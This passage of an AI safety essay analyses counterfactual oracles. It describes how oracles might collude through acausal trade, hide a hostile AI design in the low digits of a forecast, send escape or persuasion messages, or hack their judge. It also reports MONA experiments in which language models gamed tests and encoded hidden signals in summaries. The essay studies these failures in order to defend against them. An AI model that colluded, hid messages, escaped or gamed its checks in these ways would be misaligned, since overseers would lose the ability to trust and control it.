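At $\varepsilon$ = 1%, the oracle would accept any slant up to about 49. When two such questions simply followed each other in one episode, the limit was 4.9, because the gain depended on an unlikely second erasure. In the nested case, rarer erasures also strengthen the incentive.

Wei Dai then suggested a version of the worry that applies even to an oracle that cares about only one question. The oracle handling the main question might influence the oracles answering the subquestions by "simulation warfare". It would simulate copies of them and reward the copies that cooperate, so an oracle that cannot tell whether it is a copy would have a reason to cooperate too. Christiano replied that the last oracle in a series could do this to the earlier ones to get an easier question. Wei Dai thought that an oracle that looks at its question first,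 and then cares only about that question, would still have such a motive in a nest but not in a series. It is hard to say who is right about agents this capable and strange.

Hubinger's first fix was to reward the oracle only if the draw also hides the answer to every subquestion, so that no person reads anything it wrote while a reward is at stake. Wei Dai pointed out that people would then have to answer the entire tree of questions by hand. With ten subquestions per question and six levels below the top, the tree has about 1.1 million questions, which at an hour each would take one full-time employee more than 500 years. The people in the erased world would run out of resources, and the oracle would predict this outcome. Wei Dai thought it simpler to predict what some people would write after thinking normally for a while, as in his own entries, and Hubinger conceded the point.

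Hubinger had also suggested approximations, such as raising the erasure probability with each subquestion or increasing the reward exponentially with depth, so that most of the expected reward would come from complete erasures. Wei Dai's objection applies to these too, because they push the oracle towards predicting a world in which nobody can finish the work.

The next repair turns the tree into a zero-sum game. Each answer's loss is its own distance minus the average distance for the other hidden answers in the tree:

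$$L_M(Q) = d_Q - \frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{Q' \in T,\; Q' \neq Q} d_{Q'}.$$

Here $T$ is the set of questions in the tree whose answers are hidden, and $d_Q$ is the distance between the oracle's answer to $Q$ and the person's. If three hidden answers have distances of 2, 3 and 7, their losses are −3, −1.5 and 4.5, which add up to zero. If the oracle halved all three distances by making people more predictable, the total loss would still be zero.

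Hubinger doubted his own repair, partly because the sum includes only questions with erasures, which leaves a serious gap. With ten subquestions and a 1% chance of erasure for each, a hidden main question is the only hidden one about 90% of the time, and then there is nothing to subtract. He also noticed that the subtracted term doesn't depend on the answer that training is adjusting, so ordinary gradient descent, which nudges a system towards lower loss, would make exactly the same adjustments with or without the term. The repair therefore works only if designers can install the oracle's objective directly.

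Another participant found a failure that needs no coordination. The oracle could answer every question with a persuasive argument that the reader should give this same argument as their answer. A person working on the flood barrier would read it in reply to a subquestion, be convinced and copy it out. The oracle's hidden answer to the main question would be the same text, so the distance between the two answers would be zero. I think this is the most damaging objection, because it needs only one system and one gullible reader. It is another self-confirming prediction, and Hubinger's scheme allows it because people read the oracle's words during an erased episode.

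### Short answers that join up

Two low-bandwidth oracles can combine short answers into a dangerous long one, just as a single oracle could if it answered twice before its reward was final. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a case in which Alice has a question with 1,024 possible answers but trusts only five-bit messages. She could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. She has checked each list of 32 messages but none of the 1,024 pairs. If one pair would persuade her to release both oracles, each oracle has a reason to supply its half.

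Alice can split a question safely only if she can check the answer to the first part on its own. Suppose a machine has 32 circuit boards with 32 components each, and one component is faulty. Alice can ask one oracle which board has the fault, test that board, settle the oracle's reward and shut it down before she asks a second oracle which component is faulty. She can't do this with a ten-bit password, because she can't check the first five bits without the other five.

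Armstrong noted later in 2019 that ordinary causal reasoning is enough for the oracles to collude if the second one sees the first one's answer. The first half of a dangerous message gives the second oracle a good reason to finish it. He thought that oracles reasoning causally would be safe if they answered simultaneously and in isolation, which seems a little optimistic. If an honest answer earns an average reward of 0.9, a completed dangerous message earns 1, and half a message earns nothing, an oracle should send its half whenever it is more than 90% sure that the other will do the same. Isolation makes that confidence harder to reach but doesn't rule it out.

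Several entrants in *Contest* hoped to use extra oracles as a check. In one scheme, a randomly chosen number of oracles, trained from different starting points and knowing nothing about the outside world, all work on the same mathematical problem. A program shows people the result only if every output is identical, and otherwise deletes everything. The idea is that honest oracles will agree because there is one true answer, while dishonest ones will lie in different ways. A commenter replied that there might also be one most profitable lie. The entrant, who compared the scheme to lighting a campfire with nuclear weapons, wasn't confident in it either.

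The idea also works poorly for proofs. A theorem usually has many correct proofs, so honest oracles would often disagree and the program would delete correct proofs. Asking for the shortest proof would help, but then someone would have to show that no shorter one exists.

A different entry rewarded oracles partly for how closely their answers matched one another. This is a mistake because it gives the oracles an incentive to coordinate. If Alice wants to compare answers, she should score each oracle only against the outcome and use disagreement only as a warning.

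### Coordination without contact

Preventing oracles from communicating might not be enough to stop them from cooperating. In acausal trade, two agents who can't communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. LessWrong's *acausal trade* traces the idea to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who considers only the effects of its own choice defects, but one who expects similar reasoners to reach the same conclusion may cooperate. This reasoning is called superrational.

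In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong accepts that superrational oracles defeat both of his designs. A group of low-bandwidth oracles could each contribute a fragment of a hostile AI, which would take over and give them all the maximum reward. Two counterfactual oracles would be enough, each hiding in its answer the design of an AI that would reward the other. They could hide it in the least significant digits of a forecast, which would hardly affect accuracy. Armstrong doesn't claim that superrational oracles would automatically behave this way. It would depend on how they reason, their incentives and their users' precautions.

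The trade works because the draws are separate. When one oracle's answer is hidden, people will probably read the other's, build the AI it describes, and so bring about a reward for the oracle whose answer they never saw. In a follow-up, Armstrong set out when this pays. Let $G$ be what an oracle gains if people read the other's dangerous message while its own is hidden, and $L$ what it loses if both are hidden and the judge scores its answer in the ordinary way. Cooperating is worthwhile if

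$$(1-\varepsilon)\,G > \varepsilon L.$$

A gain of just over a hundredth of the loss is enough when $\varepsilon$ = 1%. Under a shared draw, the left-hand side disappears because people never read one answer while the other can earn a reward. Armstrong doesn't draw this conclusion, but it means the shared draw is useful for more than making forecasts accurate.

Alice can also remove the spare digits by having a program round every profit forecast to a whole number between −2 and 23 before she sees it. The answer then carries less than five bits of information, which leaves very little room to encode the design of an AI. Long written answers can't be rounded this way.

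In his follow-up, Armstrong also considered changing how an oracle reasons. Making it consider only the effects of its own choice doesn't solve the problem if somebody else's oracle is superrational, because that oracle can commit to the dangerous message, and the best response is then to join in. He proposed instead that the oracle first work out what everyone else would do if it gave a harmless default answer, then choose its best response to that behaviour. A potential partner gains nothing by cooperating with the default, so no deal forms. But a partner could pretend that it would send the dangerous message whatever happened, and the oracle would have to detect the bluff. Armstrong also expected an agent with this rule to build successors without it, because the rule makes the agent miss useful deals.

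A related argument applies to past oracles. Suppose certain answers would lead people to free every later oracle. An oracle considering such an answer may reason that earlier oracles in its position probably reached the same conclusion. Its choice can't change what they did, but it is evidence about it. If it gives such an answer, it can therefore expect a higher chance that one of them is already free and will release it in the moments before its shutdown.

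If rewards run from 0 to 1, an honest answer earns at most $\varepsilon$ on average, because the oracle is rewarded only after an erasure, which has probability $\varepsilon$. A bad answer always looks better to the oracle if giving it raises the oracle's estimated probability of being released with full reward by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, an increase of just over one in a million is enough. The argument assumes that the oracle treats its own choice as evidence about the past, and many decision theorists think a rational agent shouldn't act on such evidence.

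*A note on misunderstanding the boundaries of models* gives the safety results for oracles as an example of results that hold within their model but fail once acausal trade is allowed. The example is fair, because the proof that the best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ assumes that the oracle's answer doesn't affect $F$ in an erased episode. A superrational oracle treats the other oracles' answers, which do affect $F$, as varying with its own.

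A commenter under *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* described a case in which the oracles have no goals and do not trade. Each of two oracles simulates the world without itself and reports the result. One predicts stock prices and the other crop yields, and both happen to produce numbers that encode the same hostile AI. In the world without the crop oracle, people read the stock oracle's forecast and build the AI, which then manipulates harvests until the yields encode it. The crop oracle's forecast is therefore correct, and the stock oracle's is correct by the same reasoning.

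This has the same structure as the case of the two oracles that both announced 10.4, but the answer is far stranger. The toy economy has only one pair of forecasts that support each other, whereas long strings of numbers might have many. The commenter gave no reason why the oracles would settle on the disastrous pair instead of an ordinary one, so the example shows only that this outcome is possible.

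The commenter's fix was to have each oracle assume that its own algorithm outputs nothing wherever it runs, including inside any other oracle's model of the world. The other oracle then behaves as if it were alone, and the same argument extends to any number of oracles. In practice, the oracle would have to find every process in its simulation that amounts to a copy of itself and blank out the result, and nobody knows how to specify what counts as a copy.

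### Messages from a future AI

In *Contest*, cousin_it proposed an oracle that predicts a message from its users' future selves. The users commit that, if the oracle stays silent, they will wait a week and then write down what they most wish they had known. He added that people could chain such oracles to relay messages from further in the future, but immediately called this a bad idea. Armstrong gave him an award for identifying this flaw.

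Suppose each oracle predicts a text that people will publish two days later:

1. On Monday an oracle predicts Wednesday's text. In the world where its answer is hidden, a hostile AI escapes on Tuesday and controls what appears on Wednesday.
2. The AI writes a text that would persuade Monday's readers to build it at once. An accurate oracle reproduces that text on Monday, and people nearly always read it.
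3. On Sunday another oracle predicts Tuesday's text. Even if its own answer is hidden, people will probably read Monday's oracle and build the AI on Monday, so the AI controls Tuesday's text as well.
4. Saturday's oracle is in the same position, and so is every earlier one whose episode overlaps with the next.

Cousin_it concluded that such messages could travel back "from decades ahead", and that nobody should use high-bandwidth oracles. In Armstrong's version, the oracle also has an incentive to cooperate, because the AI can set the outcome to match the oracle's answer or give the oracle the maximum reward.

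The scoring affects how likely an oracle is to pass on the message. Human writing is hard to reproduce word for word, but a hostile AI can choose one exact text and stick to it. Suppose the judge requires an exact match and an oracle could reproduce a human post only once in 23,000 attempts. The oracle should then prefer the hostile text even if the chance of a takeover is only one in 10,000. (This comparison is not from the contest.) Drawing a random text from the oracle's probability distribution is much safer. One participant said that reading a single sample carries about the same chance of doom as living through the period it describes.

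That participant wanted to improve on this with ideas from differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that no individual's data can change them much. The oracle produces a hundred sample messages, of which hostile AIs might have written ten. Users read only a noisy summary from a program designed so that changing one message alters the probability of each possible result by at most about 1%. The ten hostile messages together can then alter that probability by only about 10%. Wei Dai observed that this scheme rules out most of the uses people wanted, including all of his own entries.

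Wei Dai also doubted that the AI would give anything up to influence a world other than its own. Philosophers call this kind of choice a counterfactual mugging. In the standard story, a perfect predictor tosses a coin, asks you for $100 if it lands tails, and would have given you $10,000 on heads if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying gains you nothing. An AI that refuses to pay in such cases has no motive to write to the past. But writing a text takes a powerful AI almost no effort, so even a slight concern for the other world might be enough, and I wouldn't rely on its indifference.

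A more practical reply came from an exchange about "erasure insurance", which would compensate users for a missing answer. Cousin_it agreed that users can break the chain by putting away all oracles for $N$ days whenever an oracle with an $N$-day episode has an erasure. In the world that the oracle predicts, nobody then reads another oracle's answer before the episode ends. A hostile AI can influence the forecast only if it arises on its own within those $N$ days, so messages can jump back one episode but no further.

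The pause has to cover everyone's oracles, which can mean a lot of waiting. Someone who asks a 30-day question every day, with a 1% chance of erasure each time, would spend about 23% of the time waiting. If a hundred owners did this with separate draws, at least one would have an erasure on 63% of days, and everyone would be waiting about 95% of the time. A single public draw for all of them would bring this back down to 23%. Any owner who ignored the pause would reopen the chain for the others, and an owner with a working oracle and a hundred idle competitors would have a strong reason to ignore it.

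Armstrong considered several alternatives:

- The judge could pay an oracle only if the answers of all overlapping oracles are hidden as well, although somebody would have to list those oracles.
- Users could keep episodes to a few minutes, which would leave a hostile AI almost no time to take control.
- The world could agree on a date that no episode may cross. Oracles before that date would be safe from anything that happened after it.
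- A guard could shut down the oracle without reward if a takeover seemed imminent.

The guard is attractive because it also works on an oracle that only predicts accurately and isn't seeking a deal. If a detected takeover always means zero reward, the oracle's best answer describes a world where the guard detected no takeover. However, the oracle then can't warn anyone about takeovers that the guard would catch.

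Armstrong also combined the guard with rewards that shrink over time. The oracle would collect most of its reward early in the episode but lose all of it if people shut it down before the end. For instance, if the reward rate halves every month, only about 1.6% of the total is left to earn after six months. A hostile AI that arrived then could offer the oracle so little that even a 2% risk of shutdown would outweigh it.

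Armstrong took some comfort in the thought that the chain can only hasten a hostile AI that would have been built anyway, because if nobody would ever have built one, nobody would write the first message. But a commenter asked whether two oracles with independent erasures could cooperate to create a hostile AI that nobody would otherwise have built, and Armstrong added a note to his post accepting that oracles capable of acausal trade could do so.

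### What a justification has to show

Armstrong never spelled out what would count as a good justification for running several oracles. The cases above imply at least these conditions:

- Whenever one oracle can earn a reward, every other answer that could affect its outcome is either hidden as well or was public before the question. The simplest way to arrange this is a shared draw.
- Nobody, including a person who helps to score the oracle, reads an answer while that answer or a related one can still earn a reward. For low-bandwidth oracles, whose answers people always read, each reward must be final before the next question.
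- Users have judged the safety of everything they will read in combination, and not just of each answer.
- After an erasure, users will really do what the scheme assumes, and other owners will too if their oracles bear on the same outcome.
- The oracles don't coordinate through shared reasoning, or the scheme leaves them nothing to gain by it.

One entrant in *Contest* admitted that their design might use too many oracles. Three counterfactual oracles each draft an international agreement, a low-bandwidth oracle picks the draft most likely to achieve its goal, and the judge rewards the oracle that wrote it. The entrant was right to worry, because negotiators have to read the winning draft and put it into effect before anyone can measure its success. The oracle that wrote it is therefore rewarded for what readers do with it. Hiding all three drafts under a shared random draw would remove that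 incentive, but then no agreement would take effect and the judge would have nothing to score.

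## Whether a trained oracle would care about one episode only

The safety argument depends on the oracle being myopic, meaning that it cares only about the reward of its current episode. Under Armstrong's rule, the reward ends with the episode, which Alice can confirm by reading the formula. But she can't tell from the formula whether a system trained on that reward would care about anything else, because that depends on what training produces.

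A reader of Armstrong's paper imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same escape message, $K$. Erasures would hide some copies, but Alice would eventually read one, and the oracle could then collect the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that an oracle maximising an episodic reward has no interest in the long term, and that its episode ends before Alice reads $K$. The reader asked whether this simply assumed that the AI would behave well. Armstrong answered that designers choose the oracle's utility function, the quantity it maximises, so in theory they can make it episodic. He added that if the oracle needs training, they can train it episodically too.

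A hypothetical example, not taken from that exchange, shows how complete the oracle's indifference to the future must be. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and erasures happen in one episode out of a hundred. Over the next 1,000 episodes, a perfectly accurate oracle can expect a total reward of 10, while one that escaped and took over the judge could collect nearly 1,000. Sending $K$ lowers the expected reward in the current episode by at most 0.01. The oracle would therefore gain by sending it even if it weighted later rewards at only slightly more than a hundred-thousandth of the current one.

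Armstrong's reply works for an agent whose designers write its utility function directly. Developers of machine-learning systems choose a training signal instead, and the system's goals, whatever they are, result from training. A participant in another online discussion couldn't see how shutting the oracle down after each answer would make it care about only one episode. If each reset wipes its memory, the oracle never learns anything from the shutdown, so the one-episode limit has to be part of what it maximises. Another worry in that discussion was that an oracle might expect a nearly identical successor to face a similar question and want that successor to succeed, and so still have a reason to escape.

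### The design as machine learning

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in machine-learning terms. In supervised learning, a program compares a system's output with a correct answer, called the label. It then adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the difference, called the loss. For Alice's question about profit, the label is the recorded profit.

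Wei Dai considered supervised learning safer than reinforcement learning, which can strengthen an answer that got a high reward by fooling somebody. But this holds only if the oracle can't influence the label, so its answer has to stay hidden until the judge has recorded the profit. People may still read the question while they produce the label.

The oracle also has to keep learning for as long as people use it, so that it can adjust when the world changes. Wei Dai warned that a system built with current methods might perform very badly, and possibly harmfully, while it adjusts. A random draw selects the training episodes after the oracle has answered. Armstrong's "erasure" means that the draw has selected the current episode for training.

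Wei Dai thought Armstrong's paper was wrong or misleading in calling both of its designs safe and useful. One problem he listed is that training may not produce a system that tries to minimise the loss of the current episode. Another is that an oracle that can't predict a human writer exactly might predict someone who is human-like but has non-human values.

### What the random choice guarantees

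Developers usually train a system on old data and then use it after the world has changed, when coincidental patterns in the data may no longer hold. Christiano removes this difference by choosing the erased episodes at random from all episodes. He concludes that good behaviour on the training data means good behaviour on the rest, as long as the oracle can't predict which episodes will be chosen.

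This does constrain a far-sighted oracle. It can't save its escape messages for the episodes in which people will read them, because each message has an $\varepsilon$ chance of going to the judge and getting a bad score.

The guarantee is statistical, however. Suppose the judge has scored 500 hidden answers and found nothing wrong with any of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 0.6% of the oracle's answers could be bad. If the erasure probability is 1%, people will have read about 49,500 other answers by then, and nearly 300 of those could have been bad.

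On average, people read 99 bad answers for every one that the judge scores. That may be acceptable for poor profit forecasts, but a single escape message could cause a disaster, and the first one has a 99% chance of going to a reader. Christiano's argument also covers only what the judge can measure, so a harmful answer that closely matches the recorded outcome counts as good behaviour.

### Learning from rare feedback

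Michaël Trazzi, a participant in an online discussion of the design, objected that the safety argument starts with an oracle that already maximises its reward, whereas a real system would have to learn from its past questions, answers and rewards. He argued that if erasures were about as rare as accidental escape messages, the oracle might send an escape message before it had learned much. The message could contain code for a successor, or for an assistant with a narrow task such as manipulating the stock market, rather than free the oracle itself.

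Someone suggested that an accidental message would be harmless because people would read it only in the rewarded episodes. Trazzi pointed out that people read the answer only in the unrewarded episodes, which occur with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Wei Dai suggested that developers could first train the oracle until it was useful, then rely on continual learning only to keep up with changes in the world. Trazzi agreed that this should work. The plan doesn't prove that the first training phase is safe, but nobody needs to read the oracle's answers during that phase.

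Trazzi also worried that the zero reward might stop the oracle from learning the right thing, because in 99 episodes out of 100 it would receive zero whether its answer was excellent or absurd. Wei Dai asked why the designers couldn't skip the update in episodes where the answer was read. Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem. From talking to Armstrong, he had the impression that Armstrong regarded a zero reward as equivalent to no learning, or at worst as slower learning.

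Who is right depends on the learning algorithm. A common method in reinforcement learning changes the probability of the answer just given in proportion to $r-b$, where $r$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward so far. If $b$ is zero, a zero reward changes nothing, as Armstrong thought. But suppose the oracle earns 36 in one episode out of 100 and zero in the rest, so that $b$ is 0.36. Each episode in which its answer is read then makes it slightly less likely to repeat that answer. Because the zero reward doesn't depend on the answer, these changes cancel out in the long run, but they add a lot of noise before then.

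A zero reward can be a strong training signal when it depends on the answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, a method that teaches a language model to shorten its reasoning by giving zero reward to any response above a length limit and gradually tightening the limit.

Zero rewards from read episodes can mislead a learner more under squared error, where the reward in an erased episode is never positive. A simple learner might record the average reward for each answer and repeat whichever has the highest. In Armstrong's toy economy, the honest forecast of 6 averages about −0.01. An absurd answer that the learner has given only in read episodes averages 0, so the learner chooses it instead. On average, it will give that answer 100 times before an erased episode lowers the answer's average. If answers can be long texts, the learner will never run out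 of untested ones.

The amount of data that an oracle needs also depends heavily on how it learns. The table shows roughly how many episodes it takes to tell that 6 is a better forecast than 7 for the same company, with 1% erasures and the rule $S_g$ for $g(o)=o^2$. (The figures here are derived from Armstrong's set-up, and the test is a difference of two standard errors.)

| What the oracle learns from | Episodes needed |
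|---|---|
| Rewards for its answers, including the zeros | 2.3 million |
| Rewards for its answers in erased episodes only | 270,000 |
| Recorded profits in erased episodes | 1,600 |

Skipping the episodes in which the answer is read helps, as Wei Dai expected. Supervised learning helps far more, because it uses the recorded profit, which shows how well every possible answer would have done, instead of a reward for only one answer.

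This matters even more for long episodes. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, an episode in current language model training ends when the model stops writing, and a reward can follow at once. Alice's judge may not have a score for a year, and by then her developers will probably have replaced the model that gave the answer. They can still use the recorded profit to train its successor.

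### Which methods produce myopic systems

If the oracle gets enough feedback to learn, whether it becomes myopic depends partly on the training algorithm. It can be hard to tell from the algorithm's instructions which kind of system it will tend to produce.

In the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles*, Ofer described a training procedure that sounds episodic. Whenever the system fails at an episode's goal, the procedure replaces all the system's parameters with random ones. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged. Ofer argued that after a long enough run, one should expect to find a system that succeeds in every future episode, if such a system exists.

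As a hypothetical example, suppose a myopic oracle succeeds in 90% of episodes. A manipulative oracle, which uses the answers that people read to make later questions easier, succeeds in 99%. The myopic oracle lasts ten episodes on average before a failure erases it, and the manipulative one lasts a hundred. Even if only one random set of parameters in ten produces a manipulative oracle, manipulative oracles will run in more than half of all episodes. Although no part of the procedure refers to future episodes, it selects for systems that plan for them.

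Christiano said he wouldn't call Ofer's algorithm episodic, because it optimises total performance and essentially ignores the boundaries between episodes. Wei Dai replied that he could see this only by simulating the algorithm in his head, and asked for a quicker test. Christiano knew of no mechanical test. He suggested picking a worrying property, such as taking actions that lead to high rewards in future episodes, and asking whether the algorithm is more likely to produce a system that has it. He thought Ofer's algorithm clearly is, since any system that survives for long under it must have the property. He saw no obvious mechanism for this in ordinary reinforcement learning, and said that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, to optimising the reward of each episode.

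Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, responds only to the current loss. Suppose an oracle announces 7 instead of 6 because people who read 7 will ask an easier question next week. If an erasure hides the 7, the judge compares it with the recorded profit, and the update moves the oracle back towards 6. The easier question has no effect on the update. Ofer accepted this argument from Wei Dai and withdrew his own claim for common practical algorithms. He still thought the claim applied to evolutionary algorithms, which keep the variants that do well.

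Hubinger thought far-sighted motives could arise in two ways. Developers might use a method that rewards such motives, such as population-based training, which runs many versions of a system and replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. A version that improves its own later results then has an advantage. Standard training could also produce a far-sighted system without rewarding far-sightedness, if such systems are simpler or easier for training to find.

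Wei Dai doubted the second possibility. He argued that a system's parameters probably determine how far ahead it plans, so gradient descent would keep adjusting them until the system became fully myopic. Hubinger replied that reinforcement learning usually teaches an agent to value later rewards within an episode, perhaps at a discount, but to ignore everything after an artificial boundary. He argued that in the real world, where actions in one episode affect the next, the natural generalisation is to apply the same discount past the boundary. Wei Dai answered that a supervised oracle needn't have several steps per episode, and that developers could set the weight on later steps to zero. He also thought learned goals could go wrong in so many ways that researchers should look for a general solution instead of preventing each failure separately.

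For a counterfactual oracle, Wei Dai has the better argument as long as far-sightedness changes the oracle's answers. But gradient descent corrects far-sightedness only weakly when the change is small. An oracle that shifts its forecast by 0.1 raises its expected squared error only from 1 to 1.01, and detecting the shift reliably would take about 400 erased episodes. If the motive doesn't affect the answers, gradient descent has nothing to correct. For example, an oracle might report 6 honestly because it wants people to keep using it until it has a chance to escape, and its loss would then be the same as a myopic oracle's.

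*Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes the related argument that an oracle that ignored every effect of its own predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default. It adds that nobody knows how to design training to make such an oracle more likely. An oracle that cared about only the current episode could still behave strangely. Ofer suggested that it might try to bring about many "luckier" copies of itself, in the hope of being one of them, though Christiano expected episodic training to penalise this if it appeared during training.

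### Changing the label or the judge

Turner objected to relying on a judge that is hard to hack. Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't optimise for hacking the judge, and that one should study the danger as a question about the goals a system learns. He acknowledged that an oracle that gave itself a loss of zero would stop receiving corrections. But the same is true of a system that tampers with its training in some other way or copies itself to another computer.

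Wei Dai then tried to work out which goal the designers would want the oracle to learn. At least three goals are consistent with a perfect training record:

- The oracle wants the judge to compute a low loss. It would hack the judge if it could.
- The oracle wants its answer to be close to the recorded outcome. It has no reason to hack the judge's calculation, but it might change the outcome to match its answer.
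- The oracle wants its answer to be close to the recorded outcome and acts as if it had no influence on that outcome.

As long as the oracle can't tamper with anything, all three goals lead it to forecast a profit of 6, so developers can't use its scores to tell which goal it has. Wei Dai at first thought the second goal would be enough to answer Turner. He then realised that an oracle with this goal would still look for a way out of the box, since it could change the company's profit from outside. Only the third goal removes the motive to escape, and he called an oracle with that goal "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Developers might have to examine a system's internal workings to find out which goal it had learned.

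In a later online exchange, a participant doubted that independent labels are enough, because a superintelligent model could work out that self-confirming predictions exist without having seen one in training. That seems true, but the model would also need a reason to prefer them, and independent labels are meant to keep training from giving it one.

### Experiments on short-horizon training

There is now some experimental evidence on what happens when training looks only a short way ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested the idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that increase the sum of its present and future rewards. MONA trains each action only on

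$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this estimate on what actually happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off later, provided the overseer can see in advance why they would be useful.

The researchers prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control the states or rewards after its current step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. They do this by tracing which later events can affect the quantity the agent maximises. Like Armstrong's argument, the proof therefore assumes the agent's objective and doesn't establish that training produces an agent with that objective.

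Two of the experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step tasks. In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to make the second step easy. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times using a list that was already sorted, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model got lower rewards in training but did better on tests it hadn't written. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

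In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses did so only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$. In five runs, models under ordinary training exceeded this limit. They described the finances of English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, in a more negative tone, then used the tone to make the decision. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, these models performed much worse. The MONA models scored close to 0.4, and the change did not affect their performance.

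The first step of each task corresponds roughly to an answer that a counterfactual oracle might use to make its next question easier. The models learned to exploit the connection between the steps only when training passed rewards back from the second step to the first. This supports Wei Dai's argument about gradient descent, although two steps within one task are much simpler than a series of episodes in the real world.

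Another result supports his requirement for independent labels. In one version of the loan task, a second model that training did not change made the loan decision from each summary, and the researchers rated the summary by how well that model did. The optimisation was still myopic, but the first model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the second model responded to that signal. The equivalent mistake with a counterfactual oracle would be to let somebody read a hidden answer and then score the answer by what that person did.

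The third experiment used a grid of 16 squares on which an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both and collect two rewards. To test whether MONA could remove cheating as well as prevent it, the researchers started with an agent that always cheated. Training with MONA stopped the cheating in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the intended behaviour. So myopic training can correct far-sighted behaviour that shows up during training, but the experiment used a small network and did not test a system that hides its motives.

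*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the released results for this grid and replaced the perfect overseer with imperfect ones, including some that had learned from examples to predict cheating.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

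The first two rows come from the original experiment's data, and the third comes from Heath's own run, which had 1,536 training steps instead of about a million. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. The short training also makes the zero in the last row weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either.

Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that myopic training guarantees myopic behaviour. An agent might take the first step of a harmful plan by chance, because that step earned a high reward by itself. Developers might also give a model a "character" that leads it to pursue plans its later training never encouraged. An accident in the loan experiment suggests that earlier habits can persist through training. In one ordinary reinforcement-learning run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of a penalty,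 which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model still didn't mention nationality openly and kept hiding it in the tone, probably because it had tended to avoid the subject before this training.

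## Computing the unread world in a model

An oracle learns slowly from real erasures, and each one leaves Alice without an answer. If a model could compute what would have happened had nobody read the answer, the judge could score every answer against that result and Alice could read them all. Several designs replace the random draw with such a model.

### Two versions of the same year

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* introduces the idea with a dice game. A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. In an imaginary second version, the green die shows the same number, but the red die has a six on every face. The score in the second version is higher unless the real red die also shows a six, so it is higher with probability 5/6. A model that changes one thing in this way and keeps everything the change doesn't affect is called a twin network.

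*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the counterfactual oracle as a twin network. Arrows in the paper's diagrams show which variables influence which. A system has a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to that thing and on to its reward. When a judge scores published forecasts, such a path runs from the forecast through the company's profit to the reward. The twin network contains two versions of the year, each with its own profit. The forecast affects the profit in the actual version, where people read it, but the reward depends on the profit in the version where nobody does. No path leads from the forecast through either profit to the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the real company.

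In Armstrong's toy economy, if $U$ is the profit without a published forecast, the two profits and the reward are

$$F_{\text{unread}} = U, \qquad F_{\text{read}} = 0.7U + 0.6o, \qquad R = S(F_{\text{unread}}, o).$$

A real erasure lets the judge observe the first profit directly. Without one, the judge has to calculate it, and there are two ways to do so. (The calculations that follow are not from the paper.)

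The judge can wait until the end of the year and work backwards. If the company makes 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, subtracting 3.6 and dividing by 0.7 gives 6. Every episode then produces a score. But the reward now remains undecided for a year while people act on the answer, and an oracle that persuaded someone to release it could use that time to reach the judge. The diagram has no arrow from the readers to the machine that computes the reward, so it omits this route. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram is accurate only if it gets such relationships right.

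To work backwards, the judge also needs the correct figure for people's reaction. A modest error in that figure brings back the incentive to inflate forecasts. Suppose the judge believes that publication adds 50% of the forecast to the profit, when it actually adds 60%. Its estimate of the unread profit is then $6 + o/7$, which rises with the forecast. Under squared error the best answer is 7, and under $S_g$ with $g(o)=o^2$ it is 8.4.

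Alternatively, the judge can run the model forwards before anybody reads the answer, settle the reward within seconds and shut the oracle down. This restores Armstrong's order of events. However, the oracle's best answer is now whatever the model predicts, even if the prediction is wrong. For a plain forecast, Alice could just read the model's output herself. The oracle is more useful than the model alone only when the question requires a search, such as picking one research team out of a million.

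### Planning in a world known to be false

Everitt and colleagues expected the same approach to solve incentive problems elsewhere, and Koen Holtman built a general method on it in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. A machine-learning system first learns a model of the real world. Designers then specify a second model, the planning world, by changing the first in ways they choose. The system finds the action that would work best in the planning world and performs it in the real one. Holtman applies this method to emergency stop buttons and a counterfactual oracle, among other things. In Alice's case, the planning world would be a copy of the learned model in which erasure always happens and the answer goes only to the judge, although erasure never happens in reality.

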